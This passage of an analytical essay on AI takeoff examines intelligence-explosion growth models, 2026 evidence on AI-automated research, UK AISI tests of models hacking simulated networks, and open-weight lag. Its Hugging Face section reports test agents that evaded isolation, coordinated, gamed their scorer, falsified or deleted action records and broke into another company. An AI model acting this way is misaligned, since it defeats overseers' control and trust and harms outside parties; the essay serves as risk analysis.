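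A bottleneck is one possible reason. If the 180 and 30 percent figures applied to the same projects, and only coding speed changed, the formula would imply that coding had taken about 36 percent of the time needed for a release. Even instant coding would then raise the number of releases by only 56 percent, because other work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, would take as long as before. Developers may also have written a lot of code for projects that were never worth releasing, in which case the extra code was less valuable than the old. AI could relieve a shortage of reviewers by reviewing code itself, but writing code faster would not make those projects worth releasing.

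The downloads also give a reason to doubt that output will grow with the number of AI workers. People have only so much time to try new programs, so twice as many releases may mostly compete for the same users. This matters less for an AI seeking power, which could use its software itself without finding customers.

Human reviewers and testers slow down software releases, but companies can choose to let AI approve and release code without a human reading it. A company whose competitors did this would be under pressure to follow. Each step handed to AI would bring the speed of releases closer to the speed of coding, but it would also remove somebody who might have noticed that the code did something it should not.

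## AI systems that do AI research: could the gap open suddenly?

AI research consists mostly of thinking and computing, so AI could speed it up more than it could speed up medicine or manufacturing. A better AI system may also be better at designing its successor, which would speed up the research further. If this feedback is strong enough, AI could go from being humanity's equal to vastly outclassing it within a few years or less, before rivals could catch up or governments could agree on a response. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

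### Good's argument

In 1965, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design even better ones, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

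Later writers usually describe the process as starting with an AI that does research about as well as people do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists an objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asked why the human level should be special. One economic answer is that once AI can replace human researchers, a company can expand its research staff by running more copies instead of hiring and training people.

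A more serious problem is that Good showed only that each machine could design a better one, not that each improvement would come sooner than the last. The difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. AI researchers are divided about this. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), their median estimate was about an even chance that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Earlier rounds since 2016 had about the same median.

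### The growth model

Most attempts to settle the question use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work. Let S be research effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to:

S^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

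Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in step with A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to:

A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

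| λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 6.5 years | 30 years |

The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the model normally limits λ to 1 or less. But only the difference between the exponents matters here, so a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4 would give the same times as the first row.

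A gap could open quickly even if the process never accelerates, because the starting speed matters as much as the exponents. If automation cut the first doubling of software efficiency from twelve months to one, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, would take about six months at a λ of 1.2. At a λ of 0.7, each doubling would take longer than the last, but all ten would still take only about two and a half years.

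Ord describes the model as an explosion of labour, because A measures how much work the AI can do. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would therefore not make AI a thousand times more intelligent. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making each system cleverer.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio λ/β, which can be estimated from past growth, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If it is above 1, software progress accelerates once AI does the research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the ratio at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

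*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of 1, based on estimates that AI algorithms have improved about threefold per year and the research effort behind them has grown at about the same rate. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold per year if everything that goes into an AI model is counted, which would make the ratio about 2.1. The data are too rough to show whether the true ratio is above or below 1, and the economic model's predictions change completely at that point.

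Software is only one of the ways AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating. The estimate rises to about 65% for AI that designs better chips and about 80% for AI that helps produce more of them. These hardware routes are slower because they need new equipment and factories, so rivals would have more time to notice.

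Combining the loops makes an explosion more likely. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes the money that higher output provides for further research. In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the research in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. Nobody expects infinite output in reality, so the result is best read as a prediction of extremely fast growth that something outside the model would eventually stop.

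### Are experiments the bottleneck?

The simple model includes researchers but not the computers they need for experiments. Researchers test most AI ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments. If a million AI systems doing research had to share the computers that a few thousand people share now, nearly all of them would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

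How much this would slow them down depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question in 2025 using data on AI companies' spending. In one version of their analysis, researchers and computing power appeared to replace each other fairly easily. When they accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with the largest models, the two seemed to be needed in nearly fixed proportions, which would prevent an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. A better test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, but it would be expensive.

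Many improvements may also work only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold per year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. AI systems doing research without new chips might therefore make discoveries that they could not yet use. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found such algorithms because they knew they would soon have more chips. With fixed hardware, companies would have had more reason to look for improvements that work on it.

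AI may also be good at improving some parts of its software and bad at improving others. If two parts cost the same to run and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other part, which the AI could learn to do itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Waiting limits a fast thinker in the same way.

Even with unlimited chips, coordination would still be a problem. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to make changes, test them, and use the results to decide what to change next. The standard model leaves this out, because it assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion,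 however many there already are.

Trammell therefore adds the ability to divide work and combine the results, which research can improve. If this ability grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it grows somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows much more slowly, automation raises the growth rate only once. So a λ/β above 1 in the past would not be enough to predict an explosion.

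Copies of an AI can share code and results immediately, which should make them easier to coordinate than people. But they tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, because Bohr disagreed with Einstein. Researchers could measure the effect of this similarity by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task and deadline, but hardly anyone has studied it.

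### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that believers in an intelligence explosion assume much faster growth than their evidence supports. Rendall and colleagues say his paper may be among the strongest arguments against the idea. Thorstad points out that ideas usually get harder to find and research runs into bottlenecks and physical limits. In the standard example, computer chips, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

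Chips went through about 20 doublings in that time, while research effort doubled only about four times, so the ratio λ/β was nearly 5. If AI running on those chips had done the research, progress could have accelerated even though each doubling was harder than the last. This assumes that everything else kept up. That is a strong assumption, because chipmakers also had to spend far more on each new factory.

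Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that produce it. For example, the computing power of chess programs has grown exponentially, but their Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate. Ord answers that this depends on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds, though neither ratings nor odds are the right scale for measuring power.

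Thorstad has a stronger point when he criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for assuming that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Nobody has measured that relationship, and the estimates of λ/β help little because they concern efficiency. It is reasonable to ask for better evidence before predicting unprecedented growth. But to know whether people would have time to react, we also need evidence that the growth would be slow, and Thorstad's examples provide little.

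### How long each round takes

An AI cannot help design the generation after next until the next one exists. Ord calls the time between an AI and its successor the generation time, and he thinks most models neglect it because they treat improvement as continuous. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

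This works only if the time each round of improvement takes can shrink towards zero. Some ways of improving AI take seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions, but they affect only a small part of the system and probably soon stop producing gains. Training a new model takes months, and inventing a new way to make chips can take decades. AI could shorten these times, but if every round takes at least a day, a year can hold at most 365 rounds. Ord shows that growth then can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds.

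He expects any intelligence explosion to have several stages. Growth would speed up as AI took over the work from people, then continue at a very fast but steady rate once the rounds of improvement could not get any shorter, and finally level off. It might level off well below the highest intelligence that is physically possible, for example because the system lacked data on some subjects or had reached the limits of silicon chips.

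Automated research could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a company would make a decade's progress every year. A rival six months behind, which is a small gap today, would then be behind by five years of progress at today's pace. A state could therefore gain more from being slightly ahead than the nuclear monopoly suggests. Ord adds that people would have less chance to learn from AI systems that were only moderately dangerous, and that one misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

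Long rounds of self-improvement would help people keep control by giving them time to test each new system before it started work on the next. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, or how long each round takes. This would help because growth figures alone can mislead. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be alarming, but it would not show that growth was heading for infinity, and a short period of slow growth would not rule that out. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably would not cause an explosion, though he still found one credible.

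### Can AI improve without practice?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly make it superhuman at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. He argues that automated researchers confined to a data centre would raise their systems' test scores without making the systems much better at the work the tests were supposed to represent.

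He starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it can practise. Today's systems are much better at some tasks than others, and companies often improve them by building one training exercise at a time. One supplier describes an engineer spending a week on an exercise to correct a single weakness.

AI systems need the right data to practice a job, and for most jobs that data does not exist. The internet contains millions of computer programs, but for negotiating or running a company it mostly contains descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Future systems would still need examples to learn from, even if they learn more from each one, as people commonly reply.

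Simulations might supply the missing practice, but the AI researchers would need a way to tell whether a simulation was realistic. Reed also argues, crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, that customers and opponents reveal what they want through what they do, so some of the information an AI would need does not exist until the AI enters the market. He compares an AI leaving its data centre to his own experience with the board game Twilight Imperium, where he prepares for weeks and his plans fail within minutes.

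If he is right, the most capable AI will come from companies that deploy their systems throughout the economy, which takes time and is visible to everyone. People would also keep some bargaining power, because hospitals, manufacturers and armies own data that AI companies need. He notes that Ukraine already uses its data this way.

The strongest reply is that people do well in unfamiliar situations without much practice, so AI researchers might discover how to make a system that learns as it goes. Reed doubts that they could do this without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This seems too pessimistic, because a company can test whether a system learns quickly by giving it games, programming languages and scientific problems it has never seen. Success on those tests would not prove that it could learn politics, however. Cunningham and colleagues also think progress will probably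 be narrow at first, but suggest that a narrow system might itself discover a better way to learn and so make progress broader.

AI companies can learn from the outside world, because they already serve huge numbers of customers. An AI could also be dangerous without being good at everything. It can practise writing software, doing mathematics and hacking inside a data centre, and quickly find out whether it has succeeded.

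### The evidence in 2026

AI companies already use their own systems to help build the next ones. According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and since 2025 have used agents that can write and edit entire files. Cunningham and colleagues collect the figures below.

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
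| Optimisation problems in AI research | Claude Mythos Preview beat people who had 40 hours | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for models of 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from using Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic, from its staff's own estimates |
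| Productivity gain from AI among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from the workers' own estimates |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI coding | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

All of these figures come from the companies or from people estimating their own productivity, which people often misjudge. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful research. Still, the figures all suggest that AI is helping researchers. OpenAI probably wouldn't have given AI coding 100 times its earlier share of research computing if its staff didn't find it useful, though the earlier share may have been tiny.

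AI is still uneven at research. Cunningham and colleagues report that on the companies' own tests, recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable result, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, describes four attempts at autonomous research in which AI was weak both at judging what was worth trying and at carrying it out. Systems like these can save researchers a lot of time, but they do not fully automate research, because people still have to do the parts that AI does badly.

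Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate how strong the loop is now. They measure AI capability with an index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By their estimates, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimate, the gain is about 9% per point, a little over half of the 15% needed.

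This is the most useful estimate so far, but it depends heavily on uncertain numbers. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and a lower gain would make the loop weaker. But if algorithms improve tenfold per year instead of threefold and the other estimates stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

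Forecasts vary as widely as the estimates. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective computing power (which combines more chips with better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

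Slower progress could still leave very few parties in the lead. The Interconnects newsletter article *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden takeoff. It describes an oligopoly of two or perhaps three companies with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Other companies and governments would have more time to respond than in a sudden takeoff, but they would need to know how far ahead the leaders were. Cunningham and colleagues list the information that would help most, including how fast each company's algorithms improve, how it divides research spending between people and computers, and how many of its technical advances come from AI. The companies could measure all of this, but outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish.

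## AI hacking ability in 2026: how long a lead lasts and who gets to use it

Outsiders know little about how much AI has sped up research inside AI companies, but they know much more about how well it hacks, because governments test this themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets access to leading models, often before release, and has them attack simulated computer networks. Hacking is now probably the field where AI's lead over most human professionals is best documented. AISI also measures how long freely available models take to catch up, which makes hacking a good field for checking whether such a lead lasts.

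### Breaking into simulated networks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

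In May, AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's April result within weeks, but by then Anthropic had moved ahead again.

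Both networks were easy targets because nobody was watching for intruders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

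GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI has timed human experts on only some of its shorter tasks, and the 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, so we can't tell from these results exactly how AI compares with a skilled human team. The difference in price is clearer, since an expert would probably charge more than $168 for a day's work. Whoever runs the model can also attack hundreds of networks at once.

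The conditions in Zero Energy still favoured the models in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion.
- One standard protection was off, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.
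- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence about ordinary companies than about armies or large banks. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), partly because the models did original security research that AISI had not seen in earlier tests.

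### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. For software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4 to 4.2 months, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

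These estimates are becoming less reliable as the models improve. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI has to limit how much text the models can process on each task, because without a limit the models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time. AISI does not know whether the results of spring 2026 were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

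*The AI Security Landscape*, from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, argues that recent models are in line with long-term trends. It points out that researchers in early 2025 predicted the next year's scores on a programming test fairly accurately. The Forum may be right, but steady progress can still have sudden effects, because a network's defences may keep out every model below a certain level and none above it. For example, the success rate on Zero Energy went from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

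### How far behind are open-weight models?

If any lead in AI is short, rivals and defenders will soon have the same ability, and nobody can dominate for long. Open-weight models make it possible to test this argument. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Closed models stay on their developers' computers, and customers use them over the internet.

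AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate is based on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. On short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it was at the level of a closed model almost seven months older. Epoch AI estimates a lag of about four months for AI capabilities in general.

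A lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well on the same tests. To see how large a gap in ability it represents, we also need to know how fast the leaders are improving. If ability doubles every D months, a follower that is L months behind trails by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

With ability doubling every four months, a six-month lag is a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the follower can reliably do tasks that take an expert five hours, the leader can do tasks that take 14. The table gives the factor for other lags and doubling times.

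| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 months | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.7 |

So a shorter lag does not always mean a smaller gap in ability. A follower six months behind when ability doubles every four months is further behind than a follower ten months behind when ability doubles every eight months. The first trails by 1.5 doublings and the second by 1.25.

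The lag also doesn't account for computing power. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but they need computers to run it. This hardly matters to someone running only a few attacks. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model that was much less capable on such networks. But even with the same model, a small group could run a few hundred copies, while a company or state with huge data centres could run millions.

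Developers also restrict what they release. AISI measures its lag from release dates, so the lag excludes the time a company spends using a model internally before release. The public version may also be less useful for hacking. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's statement that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards and requires extra vetting for wider access. The gap between what OpenAI and an ordinary person can do is therefore larger than the lag suggests.

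For criminals, however, the gap between open-weight and closed models may be smaller than the lag suggests, because a weaker model is more useful to them if the stronger one refuses to help. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open-weight models. They also hardly interfered when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Chinese model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was the best open-weight model yet at hacking but still far behind the leading American models.

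AISI warned that the lag it had measured could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the jumps of spring 2026, and Kimi K3's results suggest this caution was justified. The NCSC still uses a lag of four to six months to predict that open-weight models about as good at hacking as the Astra models will probably appear during 2027. Closed models might be well ahead again by then.

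### When spread helps defenders

An open-weight model is out of date by the time most people can use it. That may not matter to an attacker, because an old model is good enough to break into a system that nobody has updated for two years. It matters more to a defender, because the newest model may find weaknesses that an older one missed. The spread of open-weight models can therefore give many people the power to attack without equal power to defend themselves.

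Defenders do better if they get access to a new model first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also announced Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI labs and companies. Participants in such an alliance can look for and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers have a comparable model. AISI regards the lag as time to prepare in this way.

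How much this time helps defenders depends on how quickly they can make repairs. Suppose a leading model can find a weakness today and an open-weight model will be able to find it in five months. A company that repairs the weakness within a week will be safe long before then. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace the affected machine will be exposed for 13 months after the open-weight model can find the weakness. If the company publishes its repair, attackers may learn where the weakness was, which puts the hospital at greater risk until it installs the repair too.

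The NCSC now advises organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they cannot repair or monitor. Many organisations have put this off. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that "tech on the cheap" had left longstanding weaknesses for AI to find, and predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said in December that none of its advice was new. Organisations that ignored it when attacks required scarce experts may not have time to catch up once anyone can run a capable model.

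Recent attacks suggest that AI hacking is now a danger outside simulations. The Jakarta Post reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The British attack happened in late November. Five days later, millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of the department's online services, and the government had not said who was responsible.

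However, people call an attack AI-assisted even if AI did only a small part of the work, so these cases are weaker evidence than AISI's tests of what AI can do by itself. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will help hostile groups operate faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but probably won't change their goals. If so, the main effect for now is to strengthen human criminals and states. Governments can still deter them with threats of arrest or retaliation if they can identify the attackers.

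Disrupting a ministry for a week also does far less damage than defeating a country. Hackers can steal secrets, stop services and impose large costs, but they cannot occupy territory, and their victims can usually restore their systems. AI's lead in hacking would matter much more if it let an attacker disable an opponent's armed forces, or if an AI used it to obtain its own computers and money.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

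In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. By METR's account, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find only a few agents that had escaped separately, or perhaps one that had created several helpers.

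OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files and coordinated several projects to trick the automated scorer into giving them better scores. They also found ways to falsify or delete records of their actions. One security expert quoted in the article blames the incident on roughly 200 test tasks that were impossible to complete. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), working together let the agents pursue goals they could not have achieved individually.

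This lends some support to Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AI systems could act as one side. Hundreds of agents organised themselves without instructions and despite measures to keep them apart. But they all worked for the same company and had similar tasks, so they had an obvious reason to cooperate. We can learn little from the incident about whether models from rival companies would trust each other, or whether agents would cooperate as readily on a long and risky attempt to seize power. It also gives little reason to hope that some AIs will restrain others, since the attack went ahead even though about 500 of the agents took no part.

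The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the intruders accessed some internal datasets and credentials for several services, but that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and data. Its staff detected the intrusion with the help of AI that monitors its systems, then removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines. They also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally take days.

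So people with good tools could detect and contain an attack by several hundred agents. They also had some luck. The METR investigation found that activity had already dropped by 12 July, largely because the agents' runs had ended. A more persistent attacker might have been harder to remove. When Hugging Face published its account, it still did not know which model the attackers had used. A government in that position might not know whom to retaliate against, and could blame a foreign state for what a company's runaway agents did.

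The incident also shows a drawback of restricting powerful models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company did the analysis with GLM-5.2 instead, the Chinese open-weight model that AISI had found to be several months behind the leaders. AI companies could avoid this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, but small organisations might find it hard to get approval before they needed it.

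OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised tighter restrictions on internet access, stronger isolation and closer monitoring. Cotra thinks it might be the last such warning we get. The agents had depended on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could shut them down once it knew what they were doing. A developer can't shut down an open-weight model running on someone else's machines, and can't take the model back after publishing it. The spread of AI may keep any one company or state from dominating the others, but it also makes a dangerous AI much harder to switch off.

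## AI in firms and governments: slow adoption as a limit on power and as a way to lose it

Somebody has to give an AI the job before it can run a company's purchasing, advise a minister or command a warship, whereas a hacker does not need the victim's agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will hand over such jobs slowly, over decades, and that even a very capable AI will have little power until they do. If they are right, people would have time to respond to AI systems much more capable than humans. But each job that people give to AI also takes some control away from them, so slow adoption might only slow their loss of power.

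### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow from an older theory of how innovations take hold in a society. They divide the process into four stages, which Narayanan sets out in his slides with an example, a measure and a set of speed limits for each:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
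| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Making a product reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A method can do well on tests long before anyone can sell a dependable product based on it. Narayanan and Kapoor checked a draft of *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' guide to their argument, which quotes two of their examples. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could practise law. Epic, a health software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

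Users also take time to learn what a product is good for. In September 2025, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users had been using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. Organisations adapt even more slowly. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan called adaptation the most time-consuming stage, because whole industries, and sometimes laws, have to change. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

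The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to show each version was safe on real roads before they could deploy more cars and collect the data for the next version. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most consequential work to resemble driving more than chess.

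"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Firms, governments and voters would therefore have many chances to intervene, even if AI began to improve itself, because a better technical design does not change a hospital's rules or a court's procedures.

That is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the economy overnight, but it applies to only some of the ways an AI could gain power. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. No customer had adopted them, and the break-in did not require Hugging Face to adopt them either. Slow adoption may even help attackers by leaving defenders with older tools. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, though a capability gap between armed forces would affect the balance of power more directly than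 one between firms.

### How long factories took to electrify

Their main historical example is electricity. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built generating stations in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery about two years later. But in 1899, motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories (David 1990), and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) puts motors' share at about 78% in 1929, some 45 years after a factory first used one.

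A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a single large engine, which turned a shaft along the length of the building. Owners gained little from replacing the engine with a big electric motor, but much more from giving each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* adds that they also had to change how they organised the workplace, controlled production, and hired and trained people.

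Productivity figures fit this account. David and Wright's *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* reports that American manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

However, newer research suggests that the gains did not always take so long. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) used data from 1890 to 1940 to compare industries that had needed more or less energy before electrification, in places nearer to and further from early hydroelectric plants. Electricity raised labour productivity quickly, and the effect lasted. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* found that individual manufacturers in North Carolina that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

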